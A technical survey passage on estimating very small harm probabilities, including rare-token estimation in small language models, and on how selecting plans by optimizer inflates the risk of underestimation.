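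A defensive mixture limits the variance by capping the weights, but this doesn't help in the two-region example, where the largest weight is only 0.008, far below the cap of 10. Giving up a tenth of the proposal's draws also makes camera collisions slightly rarer in the sample. If the proposal never reached the camera region, the mixture would need 58 million draws to find it with 99% probability, ten times as many as plain Monte Carlo, because only the tenth of its draws that come from the world model could land there.

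### A mixture over all dominating points

An engineer who knows every dominating point can get a much lower cap. Suppose the circumstances are standard normal and the proposal is a normal distribution centred on a dominating point a. A draw at x then has the weight

exp(|a|²/2 − a·x)

The harmful outcomes x that a dominating point a covers lie on the far side of a plane through a, where a·x is at least |a|². Draws around a that land there therefore have weights of at most exp(−|a|²/2). With J dominating points and an equal share of draws around each, every harmful draw has a weight of at most J exp(−|a*|²/2), where a* is the dominating point closest to the centre.

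With the track's two edges at distance 5, this cap is 7.5 in a million, only 13 times the true harm probability. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 570 draws at position 0 and 1,000 at position −1. The estimates rise as the vehicle moves towards the lower edge, so the optimizer no longer gains by moving it there.

Finding all the points is the hard part. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, solved it for harm defined by a neural network or a random forest, for example when the harm is a large output from the network. With common designs these models are piecewise linear, so the search for the most probable harmful input becomes a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem that standard software can solve exactly. The algorithm finds one point, excludes the half-space it covers, and repeats the search in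 what remains until no harmful inputs are left. They proved that the relative error of the resulting mixture grows more slowly than exponentially as the harm threshold rises, provided the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normals.

That guarantee holds for any plan whose harm the network represents correctly. For most plans, a network can only approximate a simulator's behavior, and the estimate will miss any region that the approximation misses.

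### Deep-PrAE

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* deals with this by making the approximation too large on purpose. Its method, Deep-PrAE, first learns a region that contains all the harm, then estimates that region's probability.

1. Run any sampler that reaches harm often, and label each sampled circumstance as harmful or harmless.
2. For each harmless sample, draw a box with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner at the sample. Treat everything outside the boxes as possibly harmful.
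3. Train a neural network to separate harmful from harmless samples, then adjust its threshold until the region it classifies as harmless lies entirely inside the boxes.
4. Search the rest for dominating points, one at a time, excluding the half-space that each new point covers.
5. Draw from an equal mixture of normal distributions centred on those points, and average the weights, counting only draws that the network classifies as harmful.

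The boxes depend on *orthogonal monotonicity*, the assumption that if some circumstances cause harm, any circumstances at least as extreme in every input do too. So if hard braking combined with a large sensor error causes no crash, gentler braking with a smaller error causes none either. Every point in a harmless sample's box is therefore harmless, and all the harm must lie outside the boxes.

Under this assumption, and some technical conditions on the learned region, the estimate p̂ satisfies

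P(p̂ < (1 − ε)p) ≤ δ

for any chosen ε and δ between 0 and 1. The number of draws in the second stage only has to grow polynomially with ln(1/p). A badly trained network makes the estimate too high, but it does not break the guarantee.

This changes what selection does to the winner. An optimizer facing unbiased estimates favours plans with unlucky samplers, whereas an optimizer facing these upper bounds favours plans with tight bounds. It may give up a useful plan because its bound is loose, which costs usefulness and not safety. (The allowance δ still applies to each plan separately, so it adds up over a long list.)

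How loose the bounds are depends on the first stage. One term in the paper's bound on the excess region shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of first-stage samples and d is the number of inputs. Halving this term takes about four times as many samples with two inputs and about 33,000 times as many with 15.

The network reduces the number of draws needed. The boxes alone would give a valid region, but its jagged boundary creates many spurious dominating points, and the draws needed can grow in proportion to the number of points. In one example, the boxes' region had 64 dominating points, while the network's smoother region had the correct two.

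### The Deep-PrAE experiments

The first test was the two-dimensional problem on which cross-entropy with a single normal distribution gave an estimate about 50% too low. Deep-PrAE took its 10,000 first-stage samples from that faulty sampler and added 20,000 second-stage draws. Its upper and lower bounds enclosed the true value at every level of rarity tested. The box-only version's upper bound was also valid, but up to 100 times looser.

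In the second test, an automated car follows a human-driven car under a standard rule for keeping its distance. The human driver changes acceleration at random every four seconds for a minute, which gives 15 random inputs. Harm means a crash, when the gap between the cars falls below zero. With 10,000 samples, plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes. Deep-PrAE needed 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the box-only version, and its search was four times faster. The paper estimates that checking whether the crash probability is below 1 in 100 million would take Deep-PrAE 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, while plain Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months.

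The driving result is weaker evidence than the first because nobody knew the true probability. The paper infers that the estimates from single-normal cross-entropy and splitting were too low from the fact that two other estimates, which might themselves be too low, were higher. This inference is sound, but it doesn't show how close Deep-PrAE's upper bound was to the true probability. The driving problem is also only approximately monotone, so strictly the theorem does not apply to it.

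### When more extreme circumstances are safer

Suppose a car has an emergency brake that engages only when the vehicle ahead brakes very hard. If braking severity is a standard normal variable, crashes might occur only between 4.753 and 5.5, with a probability of about 1 in a million. After a single harmless sample at 6, everything from 0 to 6 counts as harmless, including all the crashes. The box-only version would report the probability of exceeding 6, which is 1 in a billion. Deep-PrAE's network might still classify the crash range as harmful if the first stage drew crashes there, but this isn't guaranteed.

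An optimizer could easily produce such a plan, because a safeguard for the worst circumstances is a natural way to lower harm. The guarantee therefore holds only if every plan the optimizer may choose is monotone, and an engineer would have to enforce this when defining the set of plans. For other problems, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* suggests training a transformation of the inputs that makes harm monotone, but does not test the idea.

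### Test points for isolated failures

Some methods instead place test points where no earlier result suggests harm. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (Vořechovský, 2022) presents one that needs only a safe or failed result for each point. It uses no score function, so it can't be misled by the slope of one.

The method transforms the inputs to standard normal variables and surrounds the origin with spheres, like the layers of an onion. The first sphere leaves a probability of 0.1 outside it, the second 0.01, and so on. With d inputs, layer i gets

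d ln(d × 10ⁱ)

test points, rounded down and spread evenly. After the first failure, the method also tests points near the boundary between safe and failed results. It always picks the candidate expected to settle the classification of the most probability. Importance sampling then estimates the harm probability from a map that gives every location the verdict of its nearest test point.

This works well in two dimensions. One test used a function from Breitung in which a ridge separates the origin from the main failure region, and the true failure probability is 11 in a million. Vořechovský found that splitting gave a wrong answer with fewer than several thousand runs, while his method was accurate after about 40.

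His "black swan" case is harder, because failure requires one input above 2 and another above 5. The probability of failure is about 6.5 in a billion, and the method finds the failure region only if a test point lands in it. If the points are evenly spaced, one will land there by the eighth layer at the latest, after about 170 runs. For an example of the same name, Breitung observed that the samples in splitting move in the right direction but may not spread widely enough to reach the failure region.

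Coverage gets worse with more inputs, even though six layers take about 100 points with two inputs and 1,325 with 20. If a failure region has a flat boundary and a probability of one in a million, about four of the sixth layer's 29 points land in it with two inputs, but on average fewer than one of 336 does with 20. Vořechovský also assumes that failures are not scattered over many small regions. In a test with many small regions, the estimates depended on which ones a run happened to find, and the error bands did not include this uncertainty.

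Reusing the same test points for every plan is another weakness, because the optimizer can then select a plan whose harm lies between them. Drawing new random directions for each plan would prevent this.

### Splitting by direction

Ordinary splitting can lose a failure region because it ranks all the simulations together and keeps only those that look closest to harm. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) divides the space around the origin into bins, each containing a range of directions. Each bin has its own threshold, so the method keeps the best simulations in a bin even when those in another bin look closer to harm.

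They tested this on Breitung's simplest example, where the score at first favours the less important of two failure regions. The reference probability is 31.9 in a million. The table gives results from 10,000 runs of each method, with 500 simulations per step. The typical error is their root-mean-square error on a logarithmic scale, converted into a factor.

| Method | Average estimate (per million) | Typical error | Simulations per run |
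|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary splitting | 32.3 | factor of 78 | 4,527 |
| Two bins, one for each failure region | 36.1 | factor of 3.2 | 4,816 |
| Two bins, upper and lower half | 37.4 | factor of 3.2 | 3,843 |
| Two bins, left and right half | 35.1 | factor of 76 | 5,093 |

The average for ordinary splitting is almost exactly right, so the low average in Kinnear and DiazDelaO's 100 runs was probably chance.

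The last row shows that the results depend heavily on the choice of bins. Dividing the plane into left and right puts the main region in the same bin as half of the less important one, so the simulations compete as before. Bins that work for one plan may fail in this way for another, and an optimizer would tend to pick the plans for which they fail.

Their second test has four equally likely failure regions and a failure probability of 1.33 in a million. Ordinary splitting often missed some regions, but because the regions are identical, its estimates still averaged 1.44 in a million with 1,000 simulations per step. Using four bins raised the average to 1.69 in a million, and using eight raised it to 2.18. The directional method found all four regions, but its errors were slightly larger and mostly on the high side.

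When the failure regions are unknown, an obvious choice is to use one bin for each combination of signs of the inputs. With 20 inputs, that makes more than a million bins, and each needs enough simulations to set its own threshold. Kanjilal and Bect suggest relying on experts or creating bins automatically during the run, which they leave to future work.

### A closer fit around one point

Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026), in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, concentrate on the harm near a single dominating point. Their method, GeoIS, approximates the boundary of the failure region with a surface that matches the boundary's curvature at that point. It draws a location along the surface and then, with probability w, takes a random step into the failure region. Otherwise it steps in the opposite direction, to catch harm that the approximate surface left out.

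When the approximation is good, the squared relative error of N draws is close to (1/w − 1)/N. Reaching a relative error of 10% then takes about 100 draws with w = 0.5 and 11 with w = 0.9, not counting the work of locating the point and measuring the curvature. The tests covered parabolic and ellipsoidal boundaries, portfolio losses, and a diffusion equation, with up to about 150 inputs. In the ellipsoid test with 11 inputs, where the harm probability is roughly 0.7 in a million, the squared relative error with w = 0.9 was about a tenth of the best cross-entropy result.

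The backward step protects against a slightly wrong boundary but doesn't help sample a distant region of harm. On the track, GeoIS aimed at the upper edge would sample a fall over the lower edge about once in 10²² draws. The theory excludes such cases by requiring one closest failure point, with all harm outside its neighbourhood clearly farther away. If Buckingham and colleagues are right that the most reliable designs sit between several equally probable failure points, optimizing for safety leads towards plans that violate this condition.

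### Harm that needs many things to go wrong

A proposal centred on the only dominating point can still be inefficient. In *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023) studied harm that occurs only if each of d normal inputs exceeds its own threshold. They proved that with a proposal centred on the most probable failure, the average squared weight divided by p² grows as the rarity parameter to the power d/2. For fixed thresholds, this ratio grows exponentially with d.

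Their formula for independent inputs with equal thresholds lets the harm probability stay at one in a million while only d varies.

| Inputs that must all exceed the threshold | Draws for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 540 |
| 2 | 1,900 |
| 5 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 310,000 |
| 20 | 100 million |

With 20 inputs, importance sampling is no better than plain Monte Carlo. Its proposal distribution is centred on the corner of the failure region, so a draw lands on the harmful side of all d thresholds with probability only 2^(−d).

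The number of inputs in the simulator matters less than how harm depends on them. When harm depends on the average of 100 inputs, the problem is as easy as one with a single input, and GeoIS slowed only slightly between 10 and 150 inputs when the boundaries were smooth. Plans that fail only when many safeguards fail together are harder, and engineers usually make systems reliable by adding such safeguards. For a plan with ten of them, 1,000 draws contain no harm in 38% of runs, which favours it over simpler plans that get the same number of draws.

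### Fixed and refitted proposals

A fixed proposal lets the engineer reuse the same simulated circumstances for every plan, but the circumstances in which a plan causes harm can be arbitrarily far from that proposal. On the track, searching again for each plan's most probable failure limits the error to a factor of 2 instead of 32,000.

This protection depends on the search finding the most probable failure. An exact solver can guarantee that for a neural network, but no method can for an arbitrary simulator. Refitting a mixture of several proposals makes missing a failure region less likely. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), such a mixture covered all three failure regions of a test problem after 12 rounds, but the harm probability there was about 3.5 in a thousand, far higher than one in a million.

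Refitting also adds errors. In the GeoIS experiments, cross-entropy refitted a full normal distribution in each round. With 151 inputs, this means estimating 151 averages and 11,476 variances and covariances from 5,000 draws. The variance of the method's estimates rose steeply with the number of inputs, and in the ellipsoid test the estimates became visibly too low. The method is unbiased in principle, and Wang and colleagues attribute the low estimates to its high variance. A version that refitted only three or five important directions avoided the problem in the diffusion test, with up to 150 inputs.

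An engineer can combine the two approaches by refitting for each plan while keeping a defensive share and the dominating points found for earlier plans. In an equal mixture of 20 components, each draw's weight is at most 20 times what it would be with any one component alone. Keeping 19 old points therefore multiplies the draws needed by at most about 20, and it prevents a plan from getting a lower estimate because its harm has moved back to a region the search has already found.

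## Testing estimators where the true probability is known

The direct way to measure an estimator's likely error is to test it on events whose true probability is known. Sometimes a formula gives that probability. Otherwise it has to come from a plain simulation that uses far more samples than the estimator does, which takes a lot of computation when the probability is tiny. Small language models make such tests practical, because one very large sample can supply the true probabilities of thousands of different events.

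### Rare tokens in small language models

A language model takes a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. For a test in 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center fed random inputs to small models, picked a target token and asked how often that token would get the highest logit.

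Hilton (2025) explains the design in a recorded talk, *Low probability estimation*. Each estimator could use about as much compute as 100,000 runs of the model. The target tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, too low to estimate by plain sampling with that much compute. The target token, such as "tree", stands in for a catastrophe. Hilton aims to use such estimates to select models that do not cause the catastrophe, so the estimate for the selected model matters, as it does for a selected plan.

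To estimate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight input distributions. Each run identifies the model's top-ranked token, so the same runs cover the whole vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens. The estimates have a relative error of about 1.5% for a token with a one-in-a-million probability. A one-in-a-billion token ranks first only about four times, so the relative error rises to 48%.

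Two of the estimators search for inputs that produce the target and use importance sampling to correct for the search. One makes each input token more or less likely according to how much it seems to raise the target's logit. The other takes a random walk from input to input, favouring changes that raise the logit.

Another estimator, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, from just before the final output. It splits each set of activations into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target and one containing everything else. It then pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real sets of activations yield 4.3 billion combinations. The pairing assumes that the two parts are independent. The method removes correlation between them, but they could still depend on each other.

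Hilton reports that the two input searches did best, followed by recombining activations, with plain sampling well behind. That ranking depended on a correction to the estimates. The loss in the 2024 comparison is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to fit other tokens' true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real user would not know any of those probabilities.

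The correction also hides errors that can lead an optimizer to pick the wrong target. It makes the estimator look much more accurate, but if a and c are positive, it doesn't change the order of the estimates. An optimizer that picks the lowest estimate would therefore pick the same target with or without the correction.

### A loss that allows estimates of zero

Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that needs no such correction. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

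q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The factor in front makes an error by a given factor add about the same loss whether q is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. An optional further factor gives the rarest targets more weight. The parameter α sets how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate by the same factor. The two penalties are equal at α = 1.5, and the penalty for underestimates is larger above that.

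Suppose the true probability is 1 in a million, and two estimators report 10 in a million and 0.1 in a million. Leaving out ε, which barely matters here, the losses at α = 1.5 are both

2(√10 + 1/√10 − 2) ≈ 2.96

At α = 2 they are

- ln 10 + 1/10 − 1 ≈ 1.40 for the overestimate
- 10 − 1 − ln 10 ≈ 6.70 for the underestimate.

At α = 3, the low end of the range that Parulekar and Liu suggest for auditing catastrophic risks, the penalty is 0.405 for the overestimate and 40.5 for the underestimate, a hundred times as large.

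An estimate of zero receives a far larger penalty, whose exact size depends on ε. With the paper's values, the penalty is about 1,070 at α = 1.5 and about 3 million at α = 2.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also built a new estimator that applies splitting to activations. It first runs the model on 65,536 random inputs, rescales the activations, and fits a heavy-tailed distribution (a Student t with five degrees of freedom) to each coordinate. The score function is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target reaches the top when the score reaches zero.

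Each step keeps the top 40% of 2,000 sets of activations, copies them, and alters the copies with a random walk that follows the slope of the fitted distribution. Estimating a probability of one in a million takes about 15 steps. The method never goes back to actual text, so it estimates the target's probability under the fitted distribution, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible input.

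The four methods were tested on models with one, two and four layers, using up to 256 tokens for each input distribution. The table gives the average loss, where lower is better.

| Layers | α | Reweighted tokens | Random walk over inputs | Recombined activations | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
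| 1 | 2 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

The input searches did badly because they often found no input that produced a rare target and so returned zero. This result reverses the ranking in Hilton's talk, probably mainly because the correction was removed, though Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had made the recombination method less accurate.

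With equal penalties, splitting performed best in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with recombination in the two-layer model. One input distribution, hex, caused the tie. Over the other seven distributions, splitting averaged 19 and recombination 52.

When the loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, as it does at α = 2, recombination performs best at every model size because its errors are mostly overestimates. Splitting is closer to the true probability for most tokens but sometimes underestimates it severely.

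All of these errors are substantial. At α = 1.5, splitting's best average loss of 17 equals the loss from being wrong by a factor of about 110 on every token. Many tokens did better than that, since a few very bad estimates can dominate the average. Splitting's lead comes from the rarest tokens. For tokens with probabilities above about 1 in 2 million, recombination had the lower loss in both the two-layer model (15 against 89) and the four-layer model (10 against 31). So at one in a million, recombination did better in this test even when both kinds of error count equally, and it is also several hundred times faster.

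### Errors that stay the same from run to run

Parulekar and Liu ran both activation methods five times on each of 264 targets. Repeat runs for the same token gave similar estimates, with a typical spread of at most a factor of 1.3. Errors varied much more between tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten for splitting and 0.6 to 1.8 for recombination. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance.

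So nearly all of the error is specific to the token, and repeating the estimate would not remove it. In the two-region example, a long enough run eventually corrects the estimate, but here a longer run only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The random walk's diagnostics showed no sign of a problem, even in runs whose estimates were far too low.

The most likely cause of the severe underestimates is the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu varied the thickness of its tails on 12 hex tokens in the two-layer model and counted the tokens whose estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. There were 11 with a normal distribution, one with their usual setting, and none with still heavier tails. There were also none with a version that allowed the coordinates to be extreme together. These results are encouraging for hex, but a user without the true probabilities would not know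 which tails to choose.

All of this evidence comes from models with at most four layers and inputs made of independent random tokens. Tests on larger models have mostly used more frequent events, where brute-force sampling is still possible. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling with deliberately unsafe versions of a model. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) tests a method related to splitting, using both small and large models. The method samples only from the original model and shifts its sampling budget towards partly written outputs that seem closer to the rare event. It therefore needs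 no fitted distribution, but it still depends on a good score for measuring that closeness.

### How much the score function matters

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how the score function affects splitting. The task was to estimate how often a language model would give an unsafe answer when a small share of its users try to provoke one. The paper compared six ways of turning a safety classifier's internal representation of each answer into a score.

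| Score | Mean relative error | Worst relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Position along the direction of greatest variation | 0.026 | 0.12 |
| Position along the line from the average safe answer to the average unsafe one | 0.028 | 0.12 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the unsafe answers | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Logistic regression | 1.2 | 20 |
| The safe-to-unsafe line, rotated by 90° | 40 | 225 |

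The construction behind the rotated line had given the most accurate estimates in an earlier test on handwritten digits, so there was a reason to try it here. Its accuracy on that problem did not predict its accuracy on this one. Anyone who validates a score on a few familiar plans and then lets an optimizer propose new ones runs the same risk.

The relative errors above 1 are overestimates, and an optimizer that selects for low estimates would tend to avoid plans whose harm probability is overestimated. The Mahalanobis score is more dangerous because it typically underestimated, giving about 70% of the reference value. That ratio stayed the same as the sample grew from 20,000 to 500,000.

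The best figures in the table call for some caution. The reference probabilities came from a limited set of conversations and were uncertain by about 28%, so an error of 2.6% means only that the estimate was close to the reference. Wang, Dong and colleagues also list each score at whichever threshold worked best, which slightly inflates the scores through the optimizer's curse. And the events were much more common than one in a million, mostly with probabilities of 1 in 10,000 or higher.

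### Testing the target with the lowest estimate

All these results are averages over targets that the testers fixed in advance or chose at random, so they leave out the effect of selection.

An estimator that is three times too high on each of 256 targets has an average squared error of 0.23, with errors measured in powers of ten. A second estimator that is exactly right on 255 of the targets and 10,000 times too low on the last scores better, at 0.06. But if the true probabilities all lie within a factor of 10,000 of one another, an optimizer looking for the lowest estimate would pick the safest target using the first estimator, and the one target that the second estimator got wrong using the second.

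Penalizing underestimates more heavily helps. At α = 2, the first estimator's loss is 0.43 and the second's is 39. But averaging still divides the error from one disastrous estimate by the number of targets, whereas an optimizer that chooses a plan because of that estimate is exposed to the full error.

A better test would imitate the selection:

1. Draw n targets at random from those with known probabilities.
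2. Estimate each one, using the budget the estimator would have in practice.
3. Take the target with the lowest estimate and divide its true probability by that estimate.
4. Repeat many times for n = 1, 10, 100 and so on.

With n = 1 this gives the ordinary error, and any increase as n grows is the error added by selection. To test a risk limit instead, one could give each target a random usefulness score, pick the most useful target whose estimated probability is under the limit, and count how often its true probability is over the limit. The reference sample isn't used to rank the targets, so selection doesn't bias its estimate of the chosen target's probability. But it would be sensible to leave out tokens that occur fewer than 50 times in that sample, because their true probabilities are too uncertain.

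The losses that Parulekar and Liu published are averages, so they are not enough to compute the result, which requires the estimate for each token. Their scatterplots show individual tokens, but only roughly. The answer is still clear for the input searches, because the lowest estimate is often zero and no finite factor can describe that error.

For splitting, the average losses do set a minimum on how far too low the lowest estimate was. On hex inputs to the two-layer model, the average loss at α = 2 was 152,000, so at least one token had a loss that high. An overestimate could not cause it, because the loss from an overestimate grows only with the logarithm of the error. An underestimate by a factor of m gives a loss below m, so that token's estimate must have been more than 152,000 times too low. No token on the list had a reference probability above 1 in 100,000, so that estimate, and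 therefore the lowest on the list, was below 0.07 in a billion. Every token's reference probability was at least 1 in a billion, so the lowest estimate was at least 15 times too low, whichever token it belonged to. The same argument for recombination gives a factor of only about 1.5.

The real factors could be much larger. Suppose all 256 tokens had the same true probability and splitting's errors followed a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.7 powers of ten, the smallest spread in the repeat runs. The lowest estimate would then typically be about 90 times too low.

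Running the test properly would not take much work or computing time. Parulekar and Liu have released their code, and *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) links to the code for the original task. Splitting takes roughly 400 seconds per token, so 256 tokens would take a little over a day.

Such a test would still cover only an optimizer that sorts a fixed list. A search that keeps altering its plans can reach one on which the estimator is less accurate than on any plan in the list. To test for this, the tester has to run the search first and then draw the very large sample for the plan it finds. Wu did something similar for a more ordinary quantity, training small networks to maximize an estimate of their own accuracy. The networks often ended up more accurate than networks trained in the usual way, so optimizing against an estimate does not always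 spoil the estimate. But checking a network's accuracy takes only a few thousand test inputs, far fewer than a rare harm requires.

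## Extrapolating from milder failures to rare harm

Extrapolation can estimate the probability of a harm from *near-misses* alone, which are milder events of the same kind, whereas importance sampling and splitting both need some way to produce the harm itself in simulation. A car may never crash in 100,000 simulated trips, but it will sometimes get too close to the vehicle ahead. An engineer can fit a curve to those events and extend it to estimate the probability of a crash.

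### Fitting a tail to near-misses

Let S be the severity of a trial, and suppose harm occurs when S exceeds h. The engineer picks a lower threshold u and treats every trial with S above u as a near-miss. For a wide range of distributions, the excess S − u approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises. (Vehtari and colleagues fit the same distribution to the largest weights in importance sampling.) The estimated harm probability is then

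p̂ = P(S > u) × (1 + k(h − u)/σ)^(−1/k)

The first factor is the share of trials that were near-misses. The engineer usually chooses the scale σ and the shape k that make the observed excesses most probable. At k = 0 the second factor becomes exp(−(h − u)/σ), an exponential tail, so events become about 2.7 times rarer each time the severity threshold h rises by σ. The tail thins more slowly if k is positive, and severity has a maximum of u + σ/|k| if k is negative.

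A higher threshold u makes the formula more likely to fit but leaves fewer near-misses. The usual check is to refit at several thresholds and see whether k stays about the same. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, included this check in a protocol for studying the toxicity of language models' answers. The protocol also requires a goodness-of-fit test and at least 500 near-misses.

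The minimum sample size proved necessary. In a pilot with 100 near-misses per condition, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise k from 0.69 to 0.97. When Zhou used 15 times as many prompts, the difference nearly disappeared, and k was 0.907 without the noise and 0.916 with it. The pilot fits had all passed the goodness-of-fit test, so passing that test does not show that a sample is large enough.

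The scale of measurement also affects the fit. Zhou's toxicity scores were probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Fits to these scores gave k between 0.9 and 1.2, and three of the four models failed the goodness-of-fit test. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds and raised the threshold, all four passed, with k between −0.18 and 0.

### How much the shape matters

Suppose one trial in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, and an exponential tail puts the harm at one in a million. The harm is then ln 1,000, or 6.9, multiples of σ beyond the threshold. If k is really 0.1 and σ is unchanged, the harm probability is

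0.001 × (1 + 0.1 × 6.9)^(−10) ≈ 5 in a million

| Shape k | Harm per million, same σ | Harm per million, same average excess | Near-misses needed to tell k from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.008 | 0.05 | 785 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 0.1 | 5 | 3.4 | 785 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 6.6 | 196 |

A real fit is closer to the column that holds the average excess fixed, because near-misses reveal their average much sooner than their shape.

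The last column comes from a formula that Zhou gives for comparing the shapes of two samples. To detect a difference Δ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each sample needs at least

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + k)²/Δ²

near-misses. That is about 1,570 for a difference of 0.1 and 393 for 0.2. Comparing one sample with the fixed value k = 0 takes half as many. At one near-miss per 1,000 trials, distinguishing k = 0.1 from an exponential tail therefore takes about 785,000 trials. By then, a plain count would be expected to include about four harms if k is 0.1 and 0.8 if k is 0.

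By large-sample theory, if the tail is exponential and there are n near-misses, the logarithm of p̂ has a standard deviation of about 18/√n when the engineer estimates k, and 7/√n when the engineer assumes that k is 0. Plain Monte Carlo on the same trials has a relative error of 32/√n. For the same accuracy, extrapolation therefore needs about a third as many trials as plain Monte Carlo when k is estimated, and about a twentieth as many when k is assumed to be 0.

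When the tail's shape is estimated from 100 near-misses, s in the multiplicative model is about 1.8. In about one fit in 20, the tail ends before the harm, so the estimated probability is zero. Among a thousand plans with a true harm probability of one in a million, about 50 would therefore appear to carry no risk.

### What an optimizer does with near-misses

Since the estimate depends only on near-misses, an optimizer can lower it by making near-misses rarer or milder. Some changes that do this also prevent the harm, but others prevent only the near-misses.

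Suppose a plan uses a steering assistant that corrects small errors but switches itself off in severe ones. The tail of its severity distribution is exponential down to the 1-in-10,000 level, beyond which σ triples. The true probability of harm, at the same severity as before, is then 22 in a million, but an exponential fit to all near-misses above the 1-in-1,000 threshold gives about 3.2 in a million. More trials at that threshold bring the estimate closer to 3.2, not 22. Raising the threshold to the 1-in-10,000 level would fix the problem here, but collecting the same number of near-misses would take ten times as many trials. With a risk limit of 5 in a million, this plan passes, while a plan with a constant σ and a true harm probability of 6 in a million fails.

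Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, describe the same problem in forecasts of how often a language model succeeds when it gets many attempts. Suppose the share of problems still unsolved after n attempts is

A/n^α + B/n^β

where A is much larger than B but α is also larger than β. The first term dominates at small n and the second at large n, so a line fitted to a few attempts follows the wrong term. With A = 1, α = 1, B = 0.01 and β = 0.2, the first term makes up 94% of the total at 10 attempts and 6% at 10,000. Extrapolating it to 10,000 attempts gives an answer 17 times too low.

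The near-misses and the harm can also have different causes. Suppose gradual braking errors cause one crash in a million trips, and sudden camera failures, which produce no near-misses, cause three more. If an optimizer reduces the σ of the braking errors by a fifth, the estimate falls from 1 to 0.18 in a million, but the true harm probability falls only from 4 to 3.2. If the same change makes camera failures more dangerous, the true probability can rise while the estimate falls. Splitting has the same problem when its score gives no warning of a failure.

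### Designs meant to fail once in ten million

An engineer who uses a normal distribution to predict the weakest part in ten million from a hundred strength tests is also relying on a tail model. In the tension example from *Cutting the Double Loop*, designs failed far more often than their target of 1 in 10 million. They were based on a conservative strength value, a single number that summarizes the test data but has no direct link to the target, so even unlimited data would not bring their failure rate to the target.

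Another method in the paper fits a normal distribution to the tests and treats the fit as exact. It converges to the right design as the number of tests grows, but with realistic numbers of tests, too many designs are less reliable than intended. In a simplified version with a fixed load, the error grows as the target failure probability falls. With 100 tests, the worst 5% of designs fail at least 2.2 times as often as they should when the target is 1 in 100, and at least 25 times as often when it is 1 in 10 million.

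If an optimizer then picks the cheapest design from several materials, it will favour materials whose test pieces happened to be strong and uniform.

The paper's remedy is to design for a higher reliability than required, with a margin calculated from the uncertainty in the fitted distribution. In the tension example, this meets the target with a chosen level of confidence. With fewer than about 50 tests and the 1-in-10-million target, the calculated reliability sometimes exceeds 100%, which the paper treats as a useful sign that the data cannot support the target.

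### Large-deviation approximations

Tong, Subramanyam and Rao (2020), in *Optimization under rare chance constraints*, estimate tiny probabilities without sampling by using large-deviation theory, the mathematics of how fast the probabilities of extreme events shrink. For normally distributed inputs, this works much like the first- and second-order reliability methods, which put a flat or curved surface, respectively, through the most probable harmful point. The first-order estimate is Φ(−d), where d is the distance from the mean to that point in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

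The first-order estimate is an upper bound on the probability of harm if the function that measures danger is concave in the uncertain inputs. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so all the harmful outcomes are on the far side of the flat surface. If the function is concave for every plan, an optimizer cannot find a plan whose estimate is too low under the model. The function is not concave for the track with a drop on each side, because danger increases in both directions.

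Tong and colleagues tested the estimates on a portfolio of 50 stocks, where harm meant losing at least 20% in ten trading days. They fitted three models to the same 1,000 days of prices and compared the estimates with ten million simulations from each model.

| Model of returns | Simulation (per million) | First-order (per million) | Second-order (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
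| Mixture of two normals | 66 | 220 | 75 |
| Mixture of three normals | 57 | 250 | 58 |

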